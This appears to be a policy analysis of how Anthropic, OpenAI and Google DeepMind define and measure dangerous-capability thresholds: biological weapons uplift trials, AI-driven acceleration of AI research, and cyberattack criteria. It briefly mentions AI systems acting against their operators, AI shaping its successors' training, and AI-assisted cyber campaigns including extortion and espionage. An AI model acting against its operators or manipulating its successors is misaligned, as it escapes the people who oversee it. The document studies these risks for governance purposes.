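Graders can judge whether the steps in a written plan are right, but not whether the person who wrote it could carry them out in a laboratory. A score of 63% also doesn't mean a 63% chance of success. If every plan contains an error that would stop it from working, the chance of success might be close to zero with or without the model. A rubric like this gives no reason to treat 2.8 as a natural boundary between safe and dangerous.

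### Anthropic's decision in May 2025

The result mattered because Anthropic bore the burden of proof. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which sorted protections into numbered levels, the company could keep a model at the second level only if it showed that the model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It needed a convincing account of the likely threats, strong test evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills, proof that testers had tried hard enough to draw those skills out, and a forecast of how results might change before the next round. If it couldn't show all this, it would "act as though the model has surpassed" the threshold, apply the third level of protections, and check that the model didn't need the fourth.

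Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 that month under third-level protections, which include filters that block dangerous biological content in real time and tighter security against theft of the model. The company was "no longer comfortable ruling out the need" for these protections, according to its later report, though it had not found that Opus 4 crossed the threshold. It could still rule out the need for Sonnet 4, which stayed at the second level.

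In addition to the planning trial, Deloitte staff with biosecurity experience spent three days questioning the models. They judged that Opus 4 substantially increased the risk in some parts of the process, though it still made errors that would stop many actors from succeeding. They saw some improvement in Sonnet 4, but not enough to increase harm. A criterion based only on the 2.8 figure would have left both models at the second level.

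### A trial in a real laboratory

The largest public test of whether novices can do the practical work began a month later. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the research group Active Site. The 153 participants had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. They attended up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked alone on five tasks that together model the laboratory work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. Earlier hands-on studies were generally much smaller or shorter.

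Half of the participants could use the internet, but with AI tools blocked. The other half could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally catch dangerous requests. Everyone got safety training and four hours of instruction in using AI, but no scientific teaching. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered in advance that their main measure would be completion of the three core tasks.

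Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The uplift ratio is 0.79, so the AI group did slightly worse, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62. With so few successes in either group, the result is consistent both with a model that makes novices much worse and with one that more than doubles their success rate.

Other results favoured the AI group, which had higher success rates in four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in growing cells, where 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without. That gap narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants, but reached it among the 128 who attended nearly every session. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. They pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task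 by 1.42, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the registered measure.

The trial was too small because the researchers expected more novices to finish than did. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, for which about 75 people per group would have been enough. Outside forecasters were also too optimistic, predicting 12% and 27%. At the actual rate of 6.6%, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds (to a completion rate of about 12%) and 73% power to detect a tripling (to about 17%).

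The tasks in Active Site's study were in some ways easier than a real attempt. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and split it into separate tasks, so nobody had to carry out a whole project. The tasks were harder in other ways, because participants couldn't study between sessions, had to stop after eight weeks, and mostly used the models as a novice would. For instance, four in ten never uploaded an image, though a model might have spotted a problem in a photograph. More practice with AI might have helped, but people who used the models more heavily didn't do better at growing cells. The models also made mistakes that a novice couldn't easily catch, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

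In an account published by METR (2026), one of the trial's authors says that the result surprised most experts and led several to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. That seems reasonable, since many people had inferred large uplift from the models' high scores on biology tests. The author gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger effect that a future trial might find. A rise of that size would more than triple a success rate of 6.6%, but it would increase the 55% success rate for growing cells without AI by about a quarter.

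A large uplift in the laboratory would raise the real risk by a smaller factor. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters judged that if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift, a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely. Their forecasts of biological risk also converged after they saw the trial's results and one another's answers.

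AI helped novices more in computer-based trials than in the laboratory trial. In a 2026 comparison across eight sets of biosecurity-related problems, novices with AI were about 4.2 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The plausible range was 2.6 to 6.9, which begins roughly where the laboratory trial's range ends. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model released after the laboratory trial, also reports a gain for trained people. In a planning exercise, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 with AI and 0.37 without, though graders didn't consider even the best plans fully workable.

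These results are compatible because answering a question and completing an experiment are different tasks. But a developer that wanted its model to stay below the threshold could cite the laboratory trial, and a critic could cite the computer-based one. The thresholds at all three companies are about creating or using a weapon, so the laboratory evidence is closer to what they describe, although it comes from older models.

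### The zone of ambiguity

In its February 2026 account of the policy rewrite, Anthropic described its evidence on model risk as a "zone of ambiguity". Its models now pass most of the tests it can run quickly and easily, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model is low, but passing doesn't show that the risk is high either. Anthropic had also supported an extensive laboratory trial, and says that the results of such work remain ambiguous, especially because stronger models are available by the time a study ends.

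The February Risk Report shows that the quick tests could no longer settle much. Human experts score 22% on a set of virology questions with images, while Claude Opus 4.6, then Anthropic's most capable model, scored 48%. Even Anthropic's weaker models beat the experts, so it reports the figure only to show the trend. On two longer virology exercises, the best scores among its models under third-level protections were 0.89 and 0.91, above the alarm level of 0.8. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds the same problem across the industry. Public biology tests have saturated quickly, including those meant to measure practical lab skills, and it isn't clear what this implies for real attacks. Developers publish too little about most of their other tests for outsiders to judge them.

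Laboratory trials could fill the gap, but they take too long. The Active Site trial needed four people's full attention for over a year, but companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial. When Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, none of their participants had used Opus 4.6.

Money is less of an obstacle. The trial cost $1.9 million, which METR compares with an estimated $2.9 million for one leading set of biology test questions and $0.4 million for another. The METR account proposes running large trials about every six months and using the results to interpret the quick tests. Vaccaro and colleagues similarly suggest predicting a new model's uplift from its test scores, using a formula fitted to earlier human trials. They would run a new trial only as a spot check or when the prediction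 is worrying. This could work if researchers had enough trials to fit the formula and enough tests that models hadn't already saturated, but at present they have few of either.

Part of the ambiguity is that "significant" is undefined. The laboratory trial's pooled range of 0.74 to 2.62 is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 fell short on tasks of this kind if "significant" means at least a tripling, but it is inconclusive if "significant" means at least a doubling.

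Vaccaro and colleagues therefore object to researchers treating "no significant difference" as a finding of safety. They ask for equivalence tests, in which researchers first state the largest effect they consider harmless and then check whether the data rule out a larger one. A good reason to require these tests is that developers would have to decide in advance how large an effect they consider harmless.

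### Does doubt count as a crossing?

The argument for requiring proof of safety, as Anthropic's 2025 rule did, comes from the costs of the two possible errors. Stronger protections are worth having if

chance that the model is over the threshold × harm the protections would prevent > cost of the protections

If the harm would be fifty times the cost of the protections, they are worthwhile once the chance of harm exceeds 2%. No feasible trial could lower the estimated chance to 2% for a model that passes most of the quick tests, so a developer that waits for proof of danger accepts a risk it could have cheaply reduced.

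In this case, Anthropic says it could implement the protections alone and at reasonable cost. The METR account argues that developers should build safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because early use gives them time to find weaknesses and stop blocking legitimate questions. The protections still inconvenience some users. By February 2026, Anthropic had allowed one large life sciences company up to 10,000 exemptions from its filters, and a few hundred other users also had exemptions.

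Waiting for evidence is safer when a company runs the model on its own servers, because it can tighten the safeguards after a worrying trial. In METR's account, a few months of somewhat higher risk is acceptable if misuse is unlikely. A company can't tighten the safeguards on a model people have already downloaded, so if it plans to allow downloads, it has more reason to treat an uncertain result as if the model had crossed the threshold.

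Under the rule, the threshold can stop determining when the protections apply. The threshold describes a model that significantly helps novices make weapons, but the rule triggers the protections once the developer has run out of tests its models fail. Anthropic anticipated this in a footnote to the 2025 policy, writing that there may be a "substantial period" when models are not demonstrably close to the threshold but the company still can't rule out the risk. A developer with poor tests would enter that period early, even if its model were harmless.

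The rule also weakens the reason to keep measuring uplift. Since Opus 4, Anthropic has required third-level protections for every model that automated tests suggest has similar or greater general capabilities. It reserves its uplift trials for weaker models that might not need the protections, and it didn't repeat the planning trial for Opus 4.6. This is a sensible way to save money, but the working criterion has become "at least as capable as Opus 4", and nobody has shown that Opus 4 is over the threshold.

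This matters most when a company wants others to act. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would give it evidence to persuade other developers and governments to adopt protections too, but found that its uncertainty made for "a weak external case". A rival can fairly reply that Anthropic has shown only that it is cautious. Treating doubt as a crossing also gets harder to sustain at higher levels, where one company may be unable to provide some of the protections. A developer that can't provide them will be tempted to ask for more proof that the threshold has been crossed.

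The May 2025 decision to act on doubt was still reasonable, because the protections were manageable and the possible harm was enormous. But being unable to rule out that a model has crossed a threshold is different from finding that it has, and developers should report the two separately. OpenAI did so for Astra's hacking ability, reporting a firm finding within a month of its first warning. Anthropic had reported no such finding for Opus 4 by February 2026, when it still described "significant uncertainty" about how much risk the model posed.

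## What does "substantially accelerating AI research" mean when it is measured?

A trial with biology graduates has a comparison group, but a developer measuring whether AI has sped up its own research usually has none. Anthropic's researchers, for example, already use its models, and nobody knows how fast they would have worked without them. Developers have set thresholds for AI research anyway, because faster research could make every other danger arrive sooner. Anthropic warns that it could make all the other threats in its policy develop very quickly. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report* describes AI progress too fast for human oversight and governance to keep up with, and acknowledges that such scenarios are abstract, uncertain and new.

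### Four things the phrase could mean

Suppose a laboratory with 1,000 researchers adopts a new model and announces that AI is substantially accelerating its research. The laboratory might mean that the model can do the job of a new graduate, or that it could do all 1,000 jobs. It might also mean that each researcher gets twice as much done, or that the laboratory's models are improving twice as fast as before. Productivity can rise much faster than progress if researchers spend the time they save waiting for chips to run their experiments.

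The three companies' thresholds cover all four meanings:

| Meaning | Closest wording |
|---|---|
| AI replaces a junior researcher | Anthropic, March 2025: AI can fully automate entry-level AI research work |
| AI replaces the research staff | Anthropic, since April 2026: AI could fully substitute for all its research scientists and engineers. OpenAI, Critical level: a "superhuman research-scientist agent". Google DeepMind, 2025: AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI |
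| Each researcher gets more done | OpenAI, High level: as if every researcher had a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 |
| AI progress speeds up | Anthropic, since April 2026: double the rate of progress. OpenAI, Critical level: a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. Google DeepMind, 2025: progress substantially faster than historical rates |

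OpenAI wrote its two levels in April 2025, and in May 2026 it still called the framework that contains them the foundation of its approach. Google DeepMind says it has separate levels for acceleration and automation because either could raise some of the risks by itself, though the two would probably appear together.

OpenAI gives two ways to reach its Critical level. The "leading indicator" is a superhuman research scientist. The "lagging indicator" is several months of progress at five times the 2024 pace, with a generational improvement, such as the step from OpenAI's o1 model to o3, taking four weeks, for example. A laboratory that met this second criterion after three months would already have made fifteen months' worth of progress at the 2024 pace, so any useful warning has to come from the leading indicator.

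The leading indicator is the vaguer of the two. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that OpenAI gives no criterion for telling a superhuman research scientist from a model that already beats people at narrow research tasks. The essay adds that self-improvement was the only tracked category without an outside evaluator in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5. Both complaints seem fair. The missing definition would matter less if outsiders had helped judge whether the model met the indicator.

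### Anthropic's four definitions

Anthropic defined its threshold for AI research in four different ways between March 2025 and July 2026. In March 2025, it split a single threshold into two levels. A model reached the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher level if it could dramatically accelerate "effective scaling". Effective scaling is growth in effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Anthropic estimated in its policy at the time that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year from 2018 to 2024. At that rate, fitting two years of progress into one would mean roughly thousandfold growth in a year.

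In February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* dropped the junior-researcher threshold, which would have given an earlier warning, and kept only the test about compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic wrote in the new version that it "may be sensible" to add earlier or easier-to-measure thresholds with less demanding protections, but it has not done so in later versions.

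Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026) clarified that this test concerns the pace of progress. Under a separate test it added, a model also crosses the threshold if it could fully substitute for all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers "at competitive costs", which means within a factor of five. If those employees cost $1 billion a year, AI that could do all their work for $5 billion would count, but AI that cost $6 billion would not. A model could therefore cross the threshold because computing became cheaper, even if its capabilities stayed the same.

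If AI did 95% of the research work almost instantly and left 5% that only people could do, the staff could spend all their time on that 5% and complete about twenty times as much research as before. The AI would still not "fully" substitute for them, so Anthropic would have to rely on its other criterion, "dramatic acceleration", to cover this case.

The April definition of dramatic acceleration required that Anthropic observe or expect twice the progress it would expect without significant AI contributions, and that automation plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. More staff, more computing power and general productivity gains did not count as automation. Because expected progress counted, Anthropic could cross the threshold on a forecast. This mattered in November 2026, when people disagreed about whether it had.

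The threshold sentence is much broader than any of these tests. It covers fields in which fast progress could threaten international security, and lists energy, robotics and weapons development alongside AI. Anthropic evaluates only AI research for now, saying that it suits current models best and is easier to assess. A model that dramatically sped up weapons development but not AI research could therefore meet the threshold without being flagged by any of the tests.

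### Why steady progress does not count

In July 2026 Anthropic decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI progress continued at its usual pace or slowed down, even if Anthropic estimated that progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. The April wording had left this case open.

Suppose a laboratory's effective compute has been growing 9-fold a year. Chips become scarce, and growth would fall to 3-fold without AI's help, but AI keeps it at 9-fold. Since 9 is 3 × 3, the laboratory makes two years of progress at the slower rate in one year. The April wording would have let it count this as a doubling. The July wording doesn't, because it also requires progress to be double the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained, over at least three model generations, before AI contributed much.

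Anthropic also keeps the older comparison, so the threshold isn't crossed if a glut of chips would have doubled the pace even without AI. The trend must now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas in April the requirement was only that it "could".

Anthropic's reason is that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the research that produces better AI. If AI only offsets a slowdown from other causes, the two effects might keep balancing out, and there is less reason to expect runaway progress. The new comparison also relies partly on a past rate of progress, which Anthropic can look up, whereas the rate without AI can only be estimated.

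A weakness of the July revision is that a laboratory can depend heavily on AI without crossing the threshold. In the example, AI supplies half of the laboratory's progress, so "not crossed" doesn't mean that AI is doing little of the research. If chips became plentiful again, progress would jump and the threshold might suddenly be crossed, even though the model hadn't changed. A laboratory that depends so heavily on AI also gives it many chances to influence how its successors are trained, a danger Anthropic covers with a separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. Anthropic concedes that the AI research threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

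### From 9 to 81

To explain "double the rate of progress", Anthropic gives an example in which a year of ordinary progress brings 3 times more computing power and algorithms that are 3 times more efficient. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one:

one year at the old rate = 3 × 3 = 9 times the effective compute

one year at double the rate = 9 × 9 = 81 times the effective compute

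Progress of this kind multiplies, so doubling a rate of 9-fold growth per year means 81-fold growth per year (9 × 9). Growing 18-fold in a year is only about 1.3 times the old rate.

If computing power still grows 3-fold, algorithms have to supply the remaining 27-fold gain (81 ÷ 3). That is 3 × 3 × 3, or three years of the old algorithmic progress in one year. Algorithms must therefore improve three times as fast as before for AI as a whole to improve twice as fast.

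The factor of three depends on algorithms having supplied half of the earlier progress. More generally,

required speed-up in algorithms = 1 + (overall speed-up − 1) ÷ share of past progress due to algorithms

If algorithms supplied two thirds of past progress, they need to improve 2.5 times as fast to double total progress, compared with 4 times as fast if they supplied one third. Two laboratories that both doubled their progress could therefore have had very different amounts of help from AI.

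### How much more productive must researchers be?

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so making them three times as productive wouldn't make algorithms improve three times as fast. A common simple assumption is that labour and experiment compute matter equally:

speed-up in algorithms = √(increase in labour × increase in experiment compute)

Economists call this a Cobb-Douglas function. If experiment compute grows only as it did before, tripling the rate of algorithmic progress takes 3² = 9 times as much effective labour. Anthropic's threshold of doubled progress thus corresponds to researchers who are about nine times as productive. The same steps can convert the other companies' wording:

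| Researchers' productivity | Speed-up in algorithms | Speed-up in AI progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3 times | 2 times |
| 81 times | 9 times | 5 times |

OpenAI's High level is probably close to the first row, since giving every researcher an engineer assistant roughly doubles the workforce. Its lagging indicator for the Critical level is the last row. OpenAI could pass High while its models improved only a fifth faster, and it would then need about forty times as much labour to reach Critical by this route. Anthropic's threshold is between the two. The comparison is rough because the companies' baselines differ, but "accelerating AI research" can mean multiplying researchers' productivity by anything from 2 to 81.

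Ajeya Cotra (2026) made the same calculation in November, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. It starts from METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled. Cotra works at METR but did not work on that estimate. If software accounts for the doubling, Cotra estimates that algorithms must be improving perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast, and widens this to 2 to 3 times because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it are uncertain. Squaring that range gives a labour uplift of 4 to 9 times, so the ninefold figure is the top of Cotra's range.

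Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 times, because ideas get harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner, while the number of human researchers grows no faster than before, so AI must contribute more and more to hold the new pace. For illustration, suppose that each year's worth of ordinary algorithmic progress makes the next year's 20% harder, and that ordinary growth in staff and chips exactly makes up for it. At triple speed, difficulty rises by 1.2³, or 73%, in a year, but ordinary growth covers only 20%, which leaves a gap of a factor of 1.44. Because progress depends on the square root of labour, researchers need another 1.44² ≈ 2.1 times the productivity to close that gap, so the required multiplier rises from 9 to about 19 after one year. The 20% is arbitrary, and a lower figure would give a result closer to Cotra's.

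Cotra compares a tenfold uplift to a time warp in which researchers live through ten days for every day outside, thinking, reading and typing ten times as fast. This differs from giving each researcher nine colleagues, because ten people usually get less done than one person with ten times as long. They have to coordinate, and many steps have to happen in order. Cotra doubts that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring, however many people it added.

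Cotra inferred the figure from the observed pace, and it is very sensitive to the assumption that labour and compute matter equally. Tripling algorithmic progress takes only about 5 times the labour if labour has 70% of the weight, but about 39 times if it has 30%.

A bigger uncertainty is whether labour can replace compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this with an elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one can replace the other. Cobb-Douglas is the middle case, where σ = 1. Above 1, labour and compute can replace each other fairly well. Below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one holds research back. With equal weights and σ = 2, about 6 times the labour is enough to triple algorithmic progress. With equal weights and σ = 0.5, even infinitely many researchers could only double it. AI progress as a whole would then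 be at most 1.5 times as fast, so Anthropic could automate every research job without seeing the doubling in its definition.

For *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, the research group Forethought asked AI researchers how long it would take to make three, ten and thirty years of ordinary progress if AI made research labour abundant. Most named the time it takes to run experiments as the main constraint. One said that abundant labour wouldn't bring enormous speed-ups because a backlog of experiments was already waiting for computing power.

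Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that fully automating AI research would make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. If software supplied half of past progress and computing power grows as before, AI as a whole would improve 4.5 times as fast at the median, which is more than double but slightly below OpenAI's fivefold threshold, and 1.5 times as fast at the low end. AI may therefore replace the research staff and double the pace of progress at quite different times, so Anthropic has good reason to accept either one.

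### What task tests and surveys can measure

The simplest way to measure this is with a set of automatically scored research tasks. METR's RE-Bench, from 2024, gave AI agents and human experts the same seven research-engineering problems. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts, but with 32 hours the experts scored about twice as high as the agents. Those models are long out of date, but the result shows why a high score on short tasks doesn't mean that an AI can replace a researcher. Even a junior researcher has to notice when an experiment has gone wrong and decide what to try next, and few tests measure that. While models still failed these task tests, the tests were useful for showing that the models hadn't reached the threshold.

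Developers have therefore asked their own staff to estimate the productivity gain. In early 2026, Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, and their estimates ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. Doubling productivity would speed up AI progress by about a fifth on the equal-weights assumption, well short of the threshold.

The same survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Five of the 16 respondents answered that it already could, or probably could within three months given better tools. According to the model's system card, Anthropic went back to these five because several of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It found that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or were more pessimistic on reflection. Asking again was reasonable, but Anthropic followed up only with people who had given the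 worrying answer, so the follow-up could only lower the count. If a third of a small group of specialists misread the question, its wording was not yet precise enough to be a criterion.

Cotra reports that by November, Anthropic staff were informally describing an uplift of about 12 times from internal models, and finds that this matches the estimate of 10 surprisingly well. The match is some evidence for the estimate, but people may be answering different questions. Someone who finishes twelve small programs in the time it used to take to finish one could honestly report a twelvefold gain, even if most of those programs weren't worth writing before.

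### Productivity trials

People are also poor judges of their own speed. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who completed 246 real tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. They expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer with AI.

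That slowdown is out of date because the tools have improved a lot. METR began a larger follow-up in August 2025. Developers who returned from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, with a plausible range from 38% less to 9% more, and new recruits took about 4% less. METR considered these figures unreliable and thought they probably understated the speedup, because many developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do some tasks without AI, and those who did take part held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. In February 2026, METR announced it would redesign the experiment.

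As the tools improve, it gets harder to find people who will work without them, and those who agree are likely to be the ones who gain least from using them. Even a perfect trial would measure only how quickly people do a given task. Taking 18% less time means working about 1.2 times as fast, and if all research labour sped up that much, AI progress would speed up by only about 5%.

A July 2026 note by METR (2026) needs no comparison group. It estimates researchers' uplift from how much more code they produce:

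researcher uplift = (increase in code output)^(share of time spent coding)

This is the Cobb-Douglas function again, with code and all other work as the two inputs. METR pessimistically assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work. Suppose researchers spend 40% of their time on coding and produce ten times as much code. Their uplift is 10^0.4, or about 2.5 times, and AI progress as a whole speeds up by about 30%. So a company whose staff write ten times as much code can still be far from doubling its progress. The method works only if the extra code is as valuable as the old code. It overstates the gain if AI makes code longer or leads people to write code they would once have skipped, and understates it if AI also helps them read papers and plan experiments.

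### Capability indices and Google DeepMind's finding

Developers and evaluators use capability indices to measure the pace of AI progress, which none of these instruments measures directly. Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into one scale so that researchers can compare models over time, even after individual benchmarks saturate. METR's estimate for Anthropic used an internal version of this index.

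A doubled slope on such an index means doubled progress only if a point represents the same amount of progress everywhere on the scale. A change in pace also takes time to detect. Suppose models normally gain 12 points a year and a single model's score can be off by 3 points. Three months after the pace doubles, the newest model has gained 6 points instead of 3, and that 3-point gap is no larger than the error. After a year the gap is 12 points, which is hard to miss, but by then models have made two years' worth of ordinary progress.

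An index can't show the cause either, because a company that buys more chips could have the same curve as one that automates its research. Anthropic's definition requires only that automation is a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling, and judging whether it is takes evidence from inside the company.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that there was "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research, although AI was automating some components of the work with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Gemini 4 Argon scored above that trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of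 code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute.

That explanation may be right, but outsiders have little to check it against. If Google DeepMind had credited the same score to AI, it could have been early evidence of acceleration. The steady trend before Argon is firmer evidence that progress hadn't doubled.

About seven weeks later, the company's chief seemed to take a different view. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities and faster launches. Kavukcuoglu used the term to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors.

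Both statements can be true. AI that doubles researchers' productivity is a major factor by any ordinary standard, but on the equal-weights assumption it speeds up progress by only about a fifth, which a noisy index might not show for a year. A company can also release more often without faster progress by shipping smaller improvements. And AI could be contributing a lot while the index stays steady if progress would otherwise have slowed, a case Anthropic excluded in July. Google DeepMind could settle which of these applies by publishing its estimate of how fast the index would have risen without AI.

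## How are criteria written for cyberattacks and for AI systems that act against their operators?

Most thresholds describe only a model's skill, but the harm from cyberattacks and from AI systems that act against their operators also depends on circumstances. A model that finds software flaws is more dangerous when defenders take months to fix them than when they take hours. An AI system that acts against its operator can do only as much damage as its access allows.

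### What the cyber thresholds leave open

A model reaches OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". It could do this by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" (fairly well-protected) targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the Critical level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "of all severity levels" in many hardened critical systems without human help. It also reaches that level if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

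Google DeepMind has one cyber level, for a model that provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". This wording is closer to what people fear than OpenAI's, but it is harder to test, because a tester can watch a model break into a protected system but has to estimate expected harm from many other facts about the world.

| Threshold | Attacker | Target | Defenders' tools |
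|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Not stated | "Reasonably hardened", or any with flaws that matter in practice | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Critical | Nobody, or someone who only sets a goal | "Hardened" | Not stated |
| Google DeepMind, level 1 | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

The attacker's expertise affects which test a developer should run. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* describes two cases that Anthropic investigated in 2025. In one, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in a month and extort them. In the other, a Chinese state-sponsored group ran an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work. A trial with novices could detect the kind of help the criminal received, but it would not show how much a model helps a professional team.

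Developers can specify the attacker. Amazon's threshold concerns a moderately skilled person, such as someone with an undergraduate-level understanding of hacking. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for California and the European Union, repeats the High wording but adds that the uplift goes to "small organizations". This narrows the criterion a little, but a small organisation could be three amateurs or a professional gang.

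The word "automating" is also a problem. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post about the 2025 version, objects that AI might make human hackers far more effective before it automates their work. OpenAI could answer that it wrote "including by automating", so automation is only one example of removing a bottleneck. But it's unclear whether a model that did 80–90% of the work in a campaign would count as automating it "end-to-end". OpenAI's 2023 draft avoided this problem by suggesting that a model could be high-risk if it more than doubled operators' productivity on key hacking tasks. OpenAI later dropped the figure, and *Toward Risk Thresholds* could not establish why.

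OpenAI doesn't define "hardened" either. Meta is more specific, describing a corporate network with every software update installed and multi-factor logins. "Many" and "all severity levels" are also open to interpretation. When OpenAI concluded that Astra was at the Critical level, its published examples included working attacks on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, but the framework doesn't specify how many systems count as "many".

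The Frontier Model Forum recommends that companies settle such details in written scenarios, which should also cover the attacker's techniques, the stages of the attack and the estimated damage.

### Do defenders have the same model?

A flaw is dangerous during the time between attackers learning to exploit it and defenders fixing it:

days exposed = days defenders need to fix the flaw − days attackers need to exploit it

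Suppose defenders need 30 days and attackers need 40, so defenders usually finish first. If a model cuts the attackers' time to 5 days, systems are exposed for 25 days. If defenders use the same model to cut their own time to 8 days, the exposure falls to 3 days. The model's ability is the same in both cases, so a test of that ability would give the same result.

OpenAI's *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) points out that the same capabilities help defenders find and repair flaws and help attackers work at larger scale. In its framework, OpenAI explains the High level by the risk of upsetting the balance between attack and defence, but the threshold doesn't include a measure of that balance. Google DeepMind considers defence when it decides how tightly to guard a model against theft, and argues that automated defence and social adaptation make the strictest security unnecessary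 at its cyber level. Its threshold could also take defence into account, since better defence lowers expected harm, but Google DeepMind doesn't explain whether it counts that reduction.

Companies can give defenders a head start by limiting who gets access to a model first. OpenAI planned to offer Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and then to more defenders, and Anthropic had restricted Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April. But according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that such limits would also block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses to fix their own systems. Astra counts as Critical regardless of who gets access first, so the label alone is a poor guide to how much danger a particular release creates.

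### Setting a threshold with a network of probabilities

*Toward Risk Thresholds*, which UC Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity published in January 2026, proposes to include such circumstances with a Bayesian network, a diagram of uncertain quantities and the influences between them. Each quantity is a node with several possible states. For example, the quality of an AI-written attack message might be "novice" or "expert". An arrow from one node to another means that the state of the first affects the probabilities of the second's states. Researchers enter starting probabilities, and an algorithm updates the probabilities throughout the network when new evidence arrives.

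An invented example with two nodes shows how this works. Researchers think there is a 20% chance that a model writes fraudulent messages as well as an expert. They believe an expert-level model would pass a certain test 90% of the time and a weaker model 30% of the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is at expert level becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) ÷ (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.3) = 43%

The other node is whether attacks will succeed much more often. The researchers put the chance of this at 60% if the model is at expert level and 10% if it isn't. The test result therefore raises that chance from 20% to 31%. If they had set a threshold of 25%, the model would now be over it.

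The researchers can also run the calculation backwards. If they had skipped the test but seen attacks succeed much more often, the chance that the model was at expert level would have risen from 20% to 60%. They can change one node at a time to find out which ability or defence matters most.

The paper draws its input probabilities from benchmarks, attempts by experts to misuse the model, historical records, reports on what attackers are doing, and expert opinion, which fills the gaps where data are scarce. The researchers treat each opinion as a small imaginary dataset, weighted by the expert's confidence. Suppose an expert predicts that 30% of people will click on a fraudulent message, and the researchers count this as 20 observations, 6 of them clicks. If a study of 80 people then records 44 clicks, the combined estimate is (6 + 44) ÷ 100, or 50%. The opinion affects the estimate less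 as real data accumulate.

### The phishing case

The paper tries the method on phishing, in which attackers send messages that appear to come from someone trustworthy. It starts from a sample threshold, which a model crosses if it changes attackers' methods so much that they outpace defence or the threat shifts rapidly or dramatically. The paper measures defence by how easily people can prevent attacks and recover from them. Unlike the thresholds of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, this one includes defence in its definition.

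The researchers break the phishing part of this threshold into how realistic the messages are, how well attackers choose and research their targets, how much of the work they automate, and how many attacks occur. Each becomes one or more nodes. The node for the increase in AI-enabled attacks, for example, has four possible states, and its probabilities may depend on which AI tools are available and how well existing filters work.

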